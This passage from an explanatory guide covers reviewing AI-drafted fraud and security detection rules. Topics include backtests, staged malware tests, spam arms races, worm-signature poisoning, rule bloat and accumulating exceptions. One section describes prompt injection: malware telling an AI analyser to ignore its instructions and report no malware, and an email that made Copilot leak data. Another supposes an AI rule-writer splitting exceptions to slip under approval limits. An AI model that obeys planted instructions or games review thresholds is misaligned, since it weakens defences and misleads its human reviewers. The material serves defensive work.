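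The payments firm can apply similar discipline by logging every variant the rule-writer tests and running only the final version on the held-back months. If that version fails and the rule-writer revises it after seeing the result, those months are now part of its working data, and the next version must be tested on new months. In the example with 200 useless variants, requiring a pass on a second, independent set of months cuts the chance that at least one succeeds by luck from 87% to about 2%.

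### Staging the attack

Past data may contain no example of the attack a rule is supposed to catch. In that case, the firm can carry out the attack itself under controlled conditions and see whether the rule detects it. The testers know exactly which events are harmful, so they can label all of them immediately.

*Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) describes such a test at LimaCharlie, which sells security software. Anthropic's Claude examined a piece of malware without running it and wrote eight detection rules. It then set up an isolated Windows machine and ran the malware there, and four of the eight rules raised no alert.

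| What the rule looked for | Why it raised no alert | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A web address in a PowerShell command | The address was inside a script, not in the command that started it | The rule now looks for hidden PowerShell scripts in temporary and user folders |
| A suspicious program starting MSBuild, a Microsoft tool that attackers misuse | The rule excluded everything in the Windows folder, and the malware was running from a subfolder of it | The rule now excludes only three specific subfolders |
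| Traces of a tool that disguises malware | The rule used a field that doesn't exist for that kind of event | The rule now looks for file names that begin with "LX_" |
| Contact with the attackers' web domain | The test machine had no default browser, so the malware never made contact | The rule stayed the same, and the next test triggered the lookup manually |

Three of the failures were faults in the rules, and one was a fault in the test. The MSBuild rule is especially relevant to reviewers because its exception was too broad, excluding the whole Windows folder. In a backtest on a company's ordinary records, that exception would probably have looked like an improvement, because it would have removed false alarms and the records would have contained no attack to miss.

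After Claude revised the rules, all eight raised alerts when Botelho ran the same malware again. Claude had already studied the records of the first run, so the second test shows only that the revised rules match this sample. A version whose file names don't begin with "LX_" could escape one of them. The exercise also didn't measure false alarms, and Botelho suggests trying the rules on a few real systems to check for them. This is a vendor's account of a single sample, but the causes of failure are specific enough to be useful. The cloud computing cost 36 cents, so expense is no longer a strong reason to skip such a test.

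FORGE, Mitiga's rule-writing system, runs each draft rule on real data from several customers. This test can't show whether a rule would catch an attack that nobody attempted while the data was collected, so Mitiga plans to add staged attacks. Some drafts had passed AI review and then failed to load, so Mitiga added an automatic loading check before the more demanding tests.

The payments firm can stage attacks with test cards in a copy of its payment system. The cases come from the "must catch" list in its statement of purpose: a $45 payment with a card on the stolen-card list, ten such payments in an hour, and a purchase with a card added yesterday to an old account. Someone other than the rule-writer should design the tests and keep some of them secret, or the rule-writer may fit its rules to them. Passing shows that the rules catch these attacks, but not how often thieves attempt them,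 so the firm also needs the backtest.

### Conditions that never match

Suppose the rule-writer extends its exception to also let through any payment "if the sales channel is 'kiosk'". The firm plans to install kiosks next year, so the addition seems reasonable. No past payment has this value, so the addition doesn't change the backtest table. The new condition has no limit on the amount or the age of the account, and anyone who can set the channel field can use it.

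A condition may match nothing for more innocent reasons, such as describing a rare attack, using a field that the firm began to record only last month, or containing a mistake. In the eBay study, 44% of the rules that the compressed DeepSeek model proposed named features that did not exist, about half of them close to real names. Qu and colleagues' software rejected those rules, but a system that treats an unknown field as empty would run them without an error.

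The reviewer can find such conditions by asking how many past events match each one. To find conditions that match events but are redundant, the firm removes one condition at a time and reruns the backtest. If no decision changes, the backtest provides no evidence about that condition, however good the overall result looks.

In a blocking rule, an untested condition may be the only protection against a rare attack, so the reviewer can ask for a staged event that triggers it and keep the condition if it works. In an exception, the safer default is to remove the condition until there are real events to test it on. A thief who learned that kiosk payments go through unchecked could send thousands of them in a day, even if the condition had matched none of the past million payments. The estimate from that record, probably fewer than three matches in the next million, assumes that nothing changes.

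## Opponents who adapt to a rule or feed its author misleading examples

Thieves, spammers and intruders look for whatever the current rules let through, and they change their attacks when the rules change. This is called adversarial drift. A backtest can't show how they will adapt to a new rule, because the opponents in the old records were adapting to the old rules.

### Which spam tricks died out

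Email spam has a long public record of adversarial drift. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, distinguishes it from ordinary changes of fashion. In April 2003, spammers sent a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The craze soon passed, and the words that had identified those messages became much less useful to filters. This was an ordinary change of fashion, since it would have happened whatever the filters did.

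Spammers made other changes in response to filters. Early spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which were easy to block. When filters began searching for words like "viagra", spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation or invisible formatting code. Some filters then stripped out the clutter and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words to confuse filters that weigh each word.

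In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb measured how often such tricks disappear. They ran 495 of SpamAssassin's tests on several years of spam and sorted the tests by how often they matched over time. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, give the totals:

- 236 tests (48%) looked for tricks that fell to zero or nearly zero.
- 64 (13%) looked for tricks that stayed in steady use.
- 195 (39%) showed mixed or erratic patterns.

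Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 other spam emails and found that 51% of the tricks died out and 31% stayed in use. They had to write their own definitions because Pu and Webb had not published theirs, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against it.

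| Feature of the message | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home internet connection | 1% | 7% |

The difference probably exists partly because a spammer can retype a subject line in seconds, while the networks of hijacked computers that many spammers used to send mail are harder to replace.

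The rules may not have caused all of the declines. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak tends to become less common anyway. For example, the use of formatting code to hide words began to fall at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's rules against it appeared in 2004. Guerra and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 2,500 spam messages, which concluded that spam changes slowly, contrary to common belief.

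Old tricks also survive because spammers don't all adapt at the same speed. In 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release was the best match for about 60% of spam. An older release matched the rest better, perhaps because some spammers were still using old software. A reviewer therefore can't assume that opponents will defeat a new rule within months, or that they have abandoned an old method for good. A more useful question is how much effort or money opponents would need to avoid the rule.

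### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat filtering as a game between a filter and an opponent. The opponent can alter a harmful event to get it past the filter, but each alteration has a cost. The opponent makes the change when:

Gain from getting the event through > cost of the cheapest change that gets it through

A spammer, for instance, won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product, because the cost would then exceed the gain.

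Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter weighted each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. They set the spammer's gain at 20 units per delivered message. In the simplest version, each added word reduced that gain by one unit, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the gain ran out, and chose those most typical of legitimate mail.

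The researchers also built a filter that anticipates such changes. For each incoming message, it estimates which spam emails a spammer would have changed into that message, and takes their probability into account when deciding whether the message is spam.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94 | Not tested |
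| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught 80% of spam emails before spammers added words to them, and none afterward. The filter designed to anticipate such changes recovered nearly all of the lost detections when spammers added words, and a smaller share when they used synonyms, without raising more false alarms.

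These results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the spammer doesn't expect the filter to account for evasion, and nobody has tampered with the emails used to train the filter. When the researchers ran the game with added words for several rounds, it never settled. Spammers used certain innocent words so heavily that the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammers then dropped those words, the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email, and the cycle repeated.

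Real opponents don't know a filter's exact weights, but keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek present efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter to get past it, and demonstrate them on real spam data. A thief can likewise learn roughly what a firm's limit is by making a few payments of different sizes.

The same inequality applies to the payments firm's exception for payments under $50 from accounts more than a year old. Suppose a thief wants $450 worth of goods, which will resell for $225. The firm's rules would flag a single payment of $450, but the thief can take over an old account for $60 and make ten payments of $45, which the exception covers. The $225 gain is well above the $60 cost, so the thief has good reason to adapt.

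In the backtest, the exception saved the firm $9,600 a month, counting only staff time and missed payments. If 22 thieves a month exploited the exception, they would take $9,900, which is more than it saved.

A narrower exception could make the theft unprofitable. If it covered only one payment per account each week, and owners usually noticed a takeover within two weeks, the thief would get two payments through and resell the goods for a total of $45, less than the $60 the account cost. These prices are invented, but the firm's fraud team may be able to supply real ones. The reviewer would learn more about adaptation from even a rough estimate than from another backtest.

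### Card fraud after chip cards

Opponents can also move to something a rule doesn't cover. Britain's switch to chip and PIN, in which the terminal reads a chip in the card and the customer enters a secret number, made it harder to use a copied or stolen card in a shop. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that total card fraud fell from £252.6 million in the first half of 2004 to £219.4 million in the first half of 2005, but fraud by internet, phone and mail order rose from £70.2 million to £90.6 million. That rise offset about 38% of the reduction in other card fraud. APACS, the payments industry body that published the figures, attributed the pattern to chip and PIN.

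Remote fraud accounted for £150.8 million in 2004, about 30% of all card fraud, according to The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005). By 2008, it had reached £328.4 million, or 54%, according to Electronic Payments International. Online shopping grew over the same years, so the increase can't be entirely due to thieves changing methods. Total card fraud also fell as a share of card spending, from 0.14% to 0.12%.

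The United States adopted chip cards later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports how fraud changed as the chip share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2% to 26.4% in a year.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

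Anyone who measured only in-person fraud would have seen a 21% improvement, even though total card fraud rose by about 6%. Remote fraud also rose as a share of remote spending, so growth in online shopping doesn't fully explain the increase. The figures can't show how much of the new remote fraud came from people who would otherwise have used counterfeit cards in shops.

Even the improvement in shops may not have lasted everywhere. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) examines debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. On networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from $3.20 to $1.70 between 2015 and 2021.

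Hayashi suggests that stolen card data may explain part of the rebound. When a terminal can't read a card's chip, it may fall back on the magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy. This exception to the chip check exists for honest customers with faulty cards, but criminals can also meet its conditions.

The payments firm should therefore measure fraud across all its channels, including those that the proposed rule doesn't touch.

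### A rule that failed without an opponent

Some rules go wrong because time passes. SpamAssassin had a rule, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, to catch emails with a date far in the future, a common sign of spam. As SpamAssassin Bugzilla's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules* (2010) shows, the rule searched the date line of each email for this pattern:

```
/20[1-9][0-9]/
```

A rule that SpamAssassin released in 2007 matched any year from 2010 to 2099, which the rule's author described as "grossly in the future". The description was accurate at the time, and a backtest on real mail would have found few problems. On 1 January 2010, the rule began to match almost all new email, though spammers had done nothing to cause this.

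jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), a post by one of SpamAssassin's developers, explains the damage. An automatic scoring process had given the rule 3.5 points, and SpamAssassin by default treated a message as spam at 5 points. Every email now started with 3.5, so another 1.5 was enough. Most legitimate mail scored less than that, but about 2% of it went over the limit in the first 13 hours of the year.

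Someone had noticed the fault more than a year earlier. The developer fixed it in the development version but forgot to fix the version people were using, and nobody else noticed. On New Year's Day, O'Shea (2010) told users in *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* to install an update or set the rule's score to zero. The update changed the pattern to match years from 2020 onwards. One reader in the discussion around *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (joey, 2010) pointed out that this only moved the bug to 2020.

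A reviewer could have found the fault by changing the date on a harmless email to 2010 and running the rule on it. The same test works for other rules that mention dates, software versions or price limits. The reviewer changes the value to what it might be in a year, then in ten years, and checks whether the decision still makes sense. The SpamAssassin developer also concluded that automatic scoring shouldn't give so many points to a simple rule unless a person has vetted it.

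### Examples designed to mislead the rule-writer

An opponent can also act before a rule exists, by shaping the examples its author learns from. Research on internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, demonstrated this twenty years ago. The fastest worms spread before anyone could write a rule against them, so researchers built programs to write the rules, including Autograph in 2004 and Polygraph in 2005. These programs collected suspicious network traffic, looked for content the samples had in common, and turned it into a signature, a rule that matches the worm. They were forerunners of today's AI rule-writers, which also turn examples of attacks into rules.

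Whoever writes a worm also creates the examples used to generate its signature. In *Paragraph* (2006), James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song, who had designed Polygraph, showed that an attacker could use this to prevent or severely delay an accurate signature, even when every sample was malicious and correctly labeled. The attacker gives the samples features that look typical of the worm but that the worm doesn't need. If the signature relies on those features, later copies can leave them out and avoid detection.

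Polygraph's designers expected some harmless traffic to get into the suspicious samples by accident, and Polygraph could reportedly cope when this traffic made up 80% of them. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci et al., 2006) showed that if an attacker designed the stray traffic, 50% was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. Testing a rule-writer with random errors is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle deliberate ones.

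Attackers can also make a generator block harmless traffic, as Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok demonstrated in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). Defenders can test each signature on a collection of ordinary traffic, but Chung and Mok's *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) presented versions that such a test did not stop.

A rule that misses later attacks is usually harder for a reviewer to catch than one that blocks legitimate email. Suppose a rule-writer studies 50 phishing emails that share an odd phrase and writes a rule that looks for it. In a backtest, the rule catches all 50 and flags nothing else. That result is accurate, but the sender can drop the phrase tomorrow, and the rule would then miss the new emails. By contrast, a backtest would expose a rule that blocks the firm's own invoices, as long as the test data included some.

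In the payments case, opponents could influence the records used to support an exception. Of the 3,000 flagged payments that the exception would release, 60 (2%) are fraudulent. If accomplices added another 3,000 harmless payments of the same kind, the fraud rate would fall to 1% and the exception would look twice as safe.

### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Unlike the worm-signature programs, language models can mistake text in the material they are reading for an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. An AI rule-writer reads a lot of text from outsiders, including emails, threat reports and log entries that record what a visitor typed.

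Attackers have already tried to manipulate AI security tools. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware containing a message to any AI model that analysed it. The message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message failed against the two OpenAI models that Check Point tested.

Other attempts have worked on AI products that read text from outsiders. Also in June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Copilot doesn't write detection rules, but like ADÉ, it reads email from strangers.

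Hidden text could have worse consequences when a rule-writer reads it, because if it leads to an approved exception, that exception lets through every later attack that meets its terms. The reviewer may have no reason to suspect anything, since the proposal and its explanation can both look normal.

### What ADÉ's brittleness score measures

A rule is brittle if an attacker can avoid it with a small change. Bertiger and colleagues tried to measure this for ADÉ's email rules by examining what each rule looks for. A rule receives penalties for matching an exact internet address, domain name or file fingerprint, which attackers can easily replace. It earns rewards for approximate matches and for signs of behaviour, such as whether the recipient's organisation often hears from the sender. The formula turns these into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more brittle rule:

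Brittleness = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(k(R/P − x₀)))

R is the total reward, P is the total penalty, and k and x₀ are constants that set the shape of the curve.

Across the eleven published cases, the average was 69.1 for ADÉ's rules and 68.8 for the human rules. Bertiger and colleagues conclude that the two are quite comparable. But AI components gave ADÉ feedback on robustness while it drafted its rules, so they may have been partly fitted to this kind of measure.

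The brittleness score is also a poor guide to what a rule will miss. On fake voicemail messages, ADÉ's rule scored 68.9 and the human-written rule scored 71.7, which rates ADÉ's as slightly less brittle. Yet ADÉ's rule missed nearly all the malicious emails that the human-written rule caught, and those emails were not designed to evade it. Since it failed on existing variation, there is little reason to expect it to cope better with deliberate changes.

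Counting patterns also ignores how a rule combines them. One of ADÉ's published rules has four main parts joined by "and", so an attacker who avoids any one part evades the rule. Adding a fifth part that checks the sender's behaviour would earn another reward and lower the brittleness score, but it would also give attackers another way to evade the rule. If the parts were joined by "or", an attacker would have to avoid all of them.

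A reviewer can still use the score to find obvious weaknesses, such as a rule's dependence on a single web address. But only testing the rule on altered attacks can show whether it still catches them. Bertiger and colleagues list such tests as future work.

### Testing altered attacks

Cai and colleagues tested SIGMERGE's rules this way, and the rules missed 12% of 200 altered malicious commands. As with staged attacks, someone other than the rule-writer should design the test, starting with the changes that are easiest for an attacker to make.

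The payments firm can do this with its own records. The new rules still catch 1,140 frauds a month, and the testers ask what each thief would have had to change to qualify for the exception. Suppose 300 of these frauds were payments of $200 from accounts more than a year old. Those thieves already meet the account condition and would only need to split each payment into five payments of $40. If all of them did, the firm would lose another $60,000 a month. If only one in six did, it would lose $10,000, still more than the exception saves.

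Testers can run this test without predicting exactly what thieves will do. It shows how many known frauds would get through after one easy change, and which extra condition would stop them. For example, the testers could add a daily limit on exempt payments and count again how many get through. But the test covers only the changes somebody thought of, so passing it doesn't prove that a rule is hard to evade.

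### Tracing the examples

Each proposal should list the examples behind it and, for each one, who collected it, who could have written or altered it, and when. The number of independent sources is more useful than the number of examples, because 50 emails from one sender may all be copies of the same decoy.

Checking provenance has limits because attackers write all genuine attack emails, so a firm that rejected every example from an untrusted source would have none left to learn from. But it can be stricter about evidence that something is harmless. If a log entry or an outside report is the only reason for an exception, the reviewer should ask for confirmation from a source that an opponent couldn't have written. For the small-payments exception, the firm could check whether a few merchants or devices account for an unusual share of the harmless payments.

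The firm can also limit the harm from hidden instructions by restricting what the rule-writing AI can do. If the AI reads outside text, it should not be able to approve its own proposals, change the test data or edit the list of sources. The AI could still be misled, but these limits preserve evidence that could expose the problem.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes someone review a rule while they can still correct it. If SpamAssassin's date rule had expired at the end of 2009, it would not have affected any mail in 2010. An expiry date works less well against opponents, who can exploit a bad exception the day it takes effect.

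An exception should end automatically on the date unless someone renews it, because staff will notice when the old false alarms return. A blocking rule should stay in force until someone has reviewed the case for removing it. If it lapses, attacks may get through without an alert, and the spam record shows that old tricks can remain in use for years.

The length of the period also matters because payment firms may have to wait about 120 days for reliable fraud labels. If the small-payments exception expires after six months, the reviewer will have reliable labels for roughly the first two months of payments. If it expires after three months, the reviewer will have none and will have to decide on much the same evidence as before.

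## Rule sets that only grow, and harm spread over many small approvals

A rule without an expiry date usually stays in place by default. People add rules far more often than they revise or remove them, which causes rule bloat.

The longest record of rule growth comes from a security company that monitors hundreds of client networks. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, traced about 130,000 of the network rules it used, along with 62 million alerts from 2009 to 2018. The company's own rule set grew from 20 rules in 2008 to 2,065 in 2021. The three sets it bought from vendors grew by 11%, 15% and 29% over the two or three years on record. One vendor occasionally purged outdated rules, such as those naming servers that attackers no longer used, but its set then began growing again.

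The company was much more willing to drop a rule before it went live. Of the rules it placed in a test environment, 26% never reached production. Once a rule was live, it mostly had to flood the analysts with alerts before anyone deleted it. One developer said that if a rule caused no trouble, "there's no process to evict this rule".

Public collections show a similar pattern. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, followed 4,204 Sigma rules over nine years and found that maintainers had deleted 283 of them (7%). In a collection run by the software company Splunk, maintainers had deleted 345 of 2,655 rules (13%).

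### Whether a silent rule is waste

More than 110,000 of the security company's rules, or 85%, never raised an alert. Another 672 rules produced 80% of the alerts, and analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of those rules.

The 85% figure is rough. The alert records end in 2018 but the rule records run to 2021, so some of these rules didn't exist when the alerts were collected. But the count also leaves out vendors' rules that were added and removed before 2018, and many of those may never have raised an alert either. Among the company's own rules, which have a complete history, about 71% never raised an alert, though some of these also date from after 2018.

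A silent rule may still be worth keeping, because the attack it looks for may not have happened yet. One developer defended old rules by saying that "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version" of a hacking tool. The data partly support this argument. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the 672 busiest rules and found that 28% had been quiet until a single event set them off, in some cases thousands of times in a day. Before that day, each would have looked like a good rule to delete. Vermeer and colleagues don't say how many of these events were attacks, but they do link 106 successful intrusions to 734 alerts from 80 rules. Ranking rules by how often they fired could easily have led someone to discard some of those 80.

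But a rule can also be silent because it contains a misspelt file name or watches a system that the organisation has since replaced. Such a rule is harmful if somebody counts it as protection. Alert counts can't distinguish a broken rule from a working rule for a rare attack, but a staged attack can. The rule is worth keeping if it catches the attack, no other rule does, and an intruder could still attempt it. The company ran more than 65,000 rules on a single sensor, and most of its developers saw little harm in having that many.

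The insurance argument doesn't extend to exceptions that match nothing, which are safer to remove.

### Exceptions that outlast their reasons

Exceptions also accumulate inside existing rules, where counting the rules doesn't reveal them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, analysed 8,234 changes to the logic of Sigma rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times without widening what the rule looked for, and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later.

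One of their examples concerns a rule that watches for programs reading the memory of LSASS, the part of Windows that handles logins. Intruders do this to steal passwords. In November 2021, a maintainer added a one-line exception for a harmless Windows program to the rule, which already had seven groups of exceptions. Each exception may have been sensible, but nobody is assigned to find out why someone added it and whether that reason still holds, which has to be done before removing it.

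The exceptions also differ in how easily an attacker can use them. The LSASS exception specifies the program's full location in a protected Windows folder, so an intruder would need special privileges to put a file there. But an attacker can meet 64% of the exceptions that depend on a file's name or location by giving an ordinary program a suitable file name. The researchers found no sign that maintainers removed exceptions sooner from rules that were the only protection against a particular attack method.

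These results come from the text of a public collection, so they can't show how many attacks the exceptions let through. In a hand-checked sample, about one in six of the changes the method identified as narrowing a rule did not narrow it. Rules also get broader. Long and Evans had GPT-5 classify the purpose of each change to the Sigma rules, and it labelled 41% as expanding coverage and 30% as reducing false alarms. The two studies don't conflict, because a rule can gain new targets and keep all its old exceptions.

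When maintainers made two false-alarm fixes in a row to the same rule, the median gap between them was 32 days. The median gap was 125 days for two expansions of coverage in a row, probably in part because missed attacks draw fewer complaints.

### Twenty acceptable exceptions

Suppose the payments firm approves an exception only if it loses less than 2% of the fraud that the current rules catch. Over time, the firm approves 20 exceptions, and each loses 1.5%. The share of fraud still caught is:

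(1 − 0.015)²⁰ ≈ 74%

| Exceptions approved | Frauds caught per month | Recall | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 60.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,113 | 55.6% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 1,032 | 51.6% | 14.0% |
| 15 | 957 | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| 20 | 887 | 44.3% | 26.1% |

Every exception passes review, yet together they let through 313 more frauds a month. No reviewer would approve a single proposal that did this, but each reviewer compares a proposal with the rules in force, which already include the earlier exceptions, so no backtest shows the full 26% loss. The losses even seem to shrink, from 18 frauds a month for the first exception to about 14 for the twentieth, because by then the rules catch fewer frauds.

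A rule-writer can also get around a limit on each proposal by splitting a large exception into smaller ones. The exception for small payments would miss 60 of the 1,200 frauds, or 5%, so the firm would reject it. If the rule-writer divides it into four price bands that miss 15 frauds each, every part misses about 1.3% and passes. A rule-writer that learns from past approvals could learn to do this simply because the firm approves small exceptions and rejects large ones.

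Proposals can also do more damage together than their separate tests show. Suppose two rules catch the same 100 frauds. One proposal retires the first rule, and another adds an exception to the second that covers those frauds. If the firm tests each proposal separately against the current rules, neither test shows a missed fraud, because the other rule still catches all 100. If the firm then adopts both proposals, it misses all 100.

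Faster drafting makes each of these problems worse. At the telecom company whose AI agents write detection rules, human work per rule has fallen so far that the same staff could handle twelve times as many rules. If the payments firm approved four exceptions a year, it would take five years to reach 20, and it might notice complaints or rising losses along the way. With an AI rule-writer, it could approve 20 in a month. Reliable fraud labels can take 120 days, so all 20 would be in force before the firm learned how much the first one had cost. A rule-writer that works from a list of false alarms will always have a reason to propose another exception, whereas missed frauds seldom lead to a request for a new rule.

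### Why one rule's value depends on the others

A firm that wants to shrink its rule set can't simply score each rule and delete the worst. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using systems built by the fraud-detection company Feedzai, in which the matching rule with the highest priority determines whether a payment is accepted, declined or sent to an analyst. If the firm switches that rule off, a lower-priority rule takes over. A low-priority rule may perform very well on the few payments that reach it but very badly if applied to all of them.

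Blacklists connect rules in a less obvious way. When one rule catches a fraud, it may add the buyer's email address to a blacklist, and another rule declines later payments from that address. If the firm switches off the first rule, the second has fewer addresses to match and catches less fraud, even though nobody has edited it.

ARMS therefore evaluates whole combinations of rules. It replays past payments with some rules switched off, works out what the remaining rules and blacklists would have decided, and scores the result. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so it searches in one of three ways:

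- Random search switches off a random share of the rules many times and keeps the best result.
- Greedy search starts with the optional rules off and repeatedly switches on whichever one helps most. It can miss two mediocre rules that work well together.
- Genetic search starts with many random combinations, keeps the best, mixes pairs of them and makes a few random changes. In the final test for one merchant, it ran 1,000 rounds of 250 combinations.

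Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS on six months of payments from two online merchants. It removed about half of the first merchant's 193 rules. For the second merchant, it removed about 80% of the rules while keeping the false-positive rate at or near its old level. Experts had tuned both systems by hand for years, yet many of the rules were apparently unnecessary.

The researchers describe this as maintaining performance, but for the first merchant that meant keeping at least 95% of the original recall. A 5% loss may be acceptable if it halves the size of the system. But if the merchant did this every year and lost another 5% each time, it could lose about 23% of its recall in five years, so repeated clean-ups can cause the same gradual loss as a series of exceptions.

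The search also gets a better score for keeping fewer rules, so removing a rule that catches nothing in the month used for the search always improves the score, even if the rule protects against rare but serious attacks. ARMS lets a merchant mark some rules as mandatory, and rules against such attacks belong on that list.

The evidence has two other gaps. ARMS left the first merchant's decline rules alone because the merchant's system had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as there were confirmed frauds, and nobody had checked most of those declines. The researchers tested the smaller rule sets only on past payments, so fraudsters had no chance to respond to the missing rules.

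### Finding duplicates

Duplicate rules are the safest to remove, but finding them by hand takes a long time. LeKhac, Markos and Kechadi (2017), in *A Tree-based Approach for Detecting Redundant Business Rules*, studied rules that check the published prices of investment funds for errors. An expert needed a working day to look for connections among 20 rules, and about four more days to verify those connections against real data. Twenty rules make 190 pairs and 145 rules make 10,440, so at the same speed the expert would need 55 working days to check 145 rules for connections, before verifying any of them.

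The researchers wrote each rule as a mathematical expression and had a program look for expressions contained in other expressions. It found that 8 of 47 rules in one set, and 73 of 145 in another, were related to other rules. These rules are candidates for removal, but some may still be needed. Translating about 100 rules into expressions took more than a month.

*RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a language model to help find redundant security rules. For each rule in a collection, the system finds the five most similar rules. The model then compares each pair and recommends keeping the better rule, merging the two or keeping both. The Sigma collection contained 139 redundant rules out of 2,347 (6%), and the Splunk collection contained 58 out of 1,640 (4%).

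When RuleGenie reviewed existing Sigma rules with a small open model, it found 85% of the redundant ones, and analysts agreed with 95% of its recommendations. On existing Splunk rules, they agreed with only 73%. A wrong recommendation could remove the only rule that catches an attack. The tests compared RuleGenie's recommendations with analysts' opinions and did not measure whether the reduced rule sets missed any attacks, so its output is best treated as a list of pairs for a person to check.

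Catching duplicates when they arrive makes more sense. Shukla and colleagues tested 130 new Sigma rules and found that 89 were duplicates, but they chose the rules by hand, so the usual rate may be much lower. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026), in *Credible Threat Detection*, built a tool to flag duplicates among incoming Sigma rules. They found that the Sigma project's quality control was partly informal and that some contributors were inexperienced. In some cases, volunteers' edits to rules from commercial vendors may have made those rules easier to evade.

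Copies also go out of date, because when an author corrects a rule, the copies elsewhere stay as they were. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) found only about 94,400 distinct rules among 8.4 million public ones for YARA, a format for recognising malware. Widely shared rules scored an average of 99 out of 100 on an automatic check of how well they were written, but one of them raised 1,337 false alarms in testing. A reviewer therefore can't take a rule's popularity or neat appearance as evidence that it works.

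### A budget for lost recall

The payments firm can detect gradual losses by comparing every proposal with both the current rules and a fixed reference, which is the complete rule set as it stood at the last full review. For each proposal, a program that the rule-writer can't alter runs the reference set and the proposed set on the same labelled payments and counts the frauds that only the reference set catches.

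Suppose the firm allows exceptions to lose a total of 5% of the 1,200 frauds, or 60, between reviews. Three exceptions that lose 1.5% each would fit, but a fourth would exceed the limit. The exception for small payments would use up the whole allowance, even if it were split into four parts. When proposals arrive together, reviewers should test them one at a time, including everything already approved in each test.

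The running total is also easier to measure than a single loss. If an exception loses 18 frauds in a one-month backtest, its long-run monthly average could be between about 11 and 28 because of chance, and the firm's 2% limit is 24. One month of data therefore can't reliably show whether an exception meets the limit, but a combined loss of 313 frauds would be unmistakable.

New rules that catch other frauds shouldn't automatically refill the budget. A rule against suspicious bulk orders might catch 50 more frauds a month while exceptions let through 50 more tests of stolen cards. The total caught would stay the same, but the firm would catch fewer card tests, which its statement of purpose lists among the frauds it must catch. Counting each type of fraud on that list separately would prevent this.

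The budget covers only frauds that someone has identified, so it will understate the loss. It also shouldn't renew automatically each year, or the firm would be back to losing 5% at a time.

### Reviewing the whole set and removing rules

Before the firm resets the budget, reviewers should compare the whole rule set against the statement of purpose. For each kind of fraud the firm must catch, they list the rules that address it and the exceptions that override those rules. This can reveal a kind of fraud that no rule covers any more, or a rule that no longer serves any stated purpose.

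If there are too many exceptions to examine at once, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's work suggests starting with the broad ones that an opponent can easily qualify for. The payments firm would therefore review exceptions based on payment amount, which a thief chooses, before those based on a customer's long record with the same card.

Reviewers need to know why each rule exists. *Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026) recommends recording every rule's author, creation date, last review date, data source and expected rate of false alarms, and warns that without such records a collection of 500 rules becomes "a mystery archive that nobody wants to touch". A person should also be recorded as each rule's current owner, even if an AI drafted the rule. The record should give the reason for the rule, including what would make it unnecessary. For example, "needed until the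 old checkout page closes" gives a later reviewer a condition to check, unlike "reduces false alarms".

The owner can then test what would happen without the rule:

1. Run the complete set with and without the rule on the same labelled events, including any effect on blacklists and running counts. Compare the frauds caught and the harmless payments flagged, using the costs in the statement of purpose.
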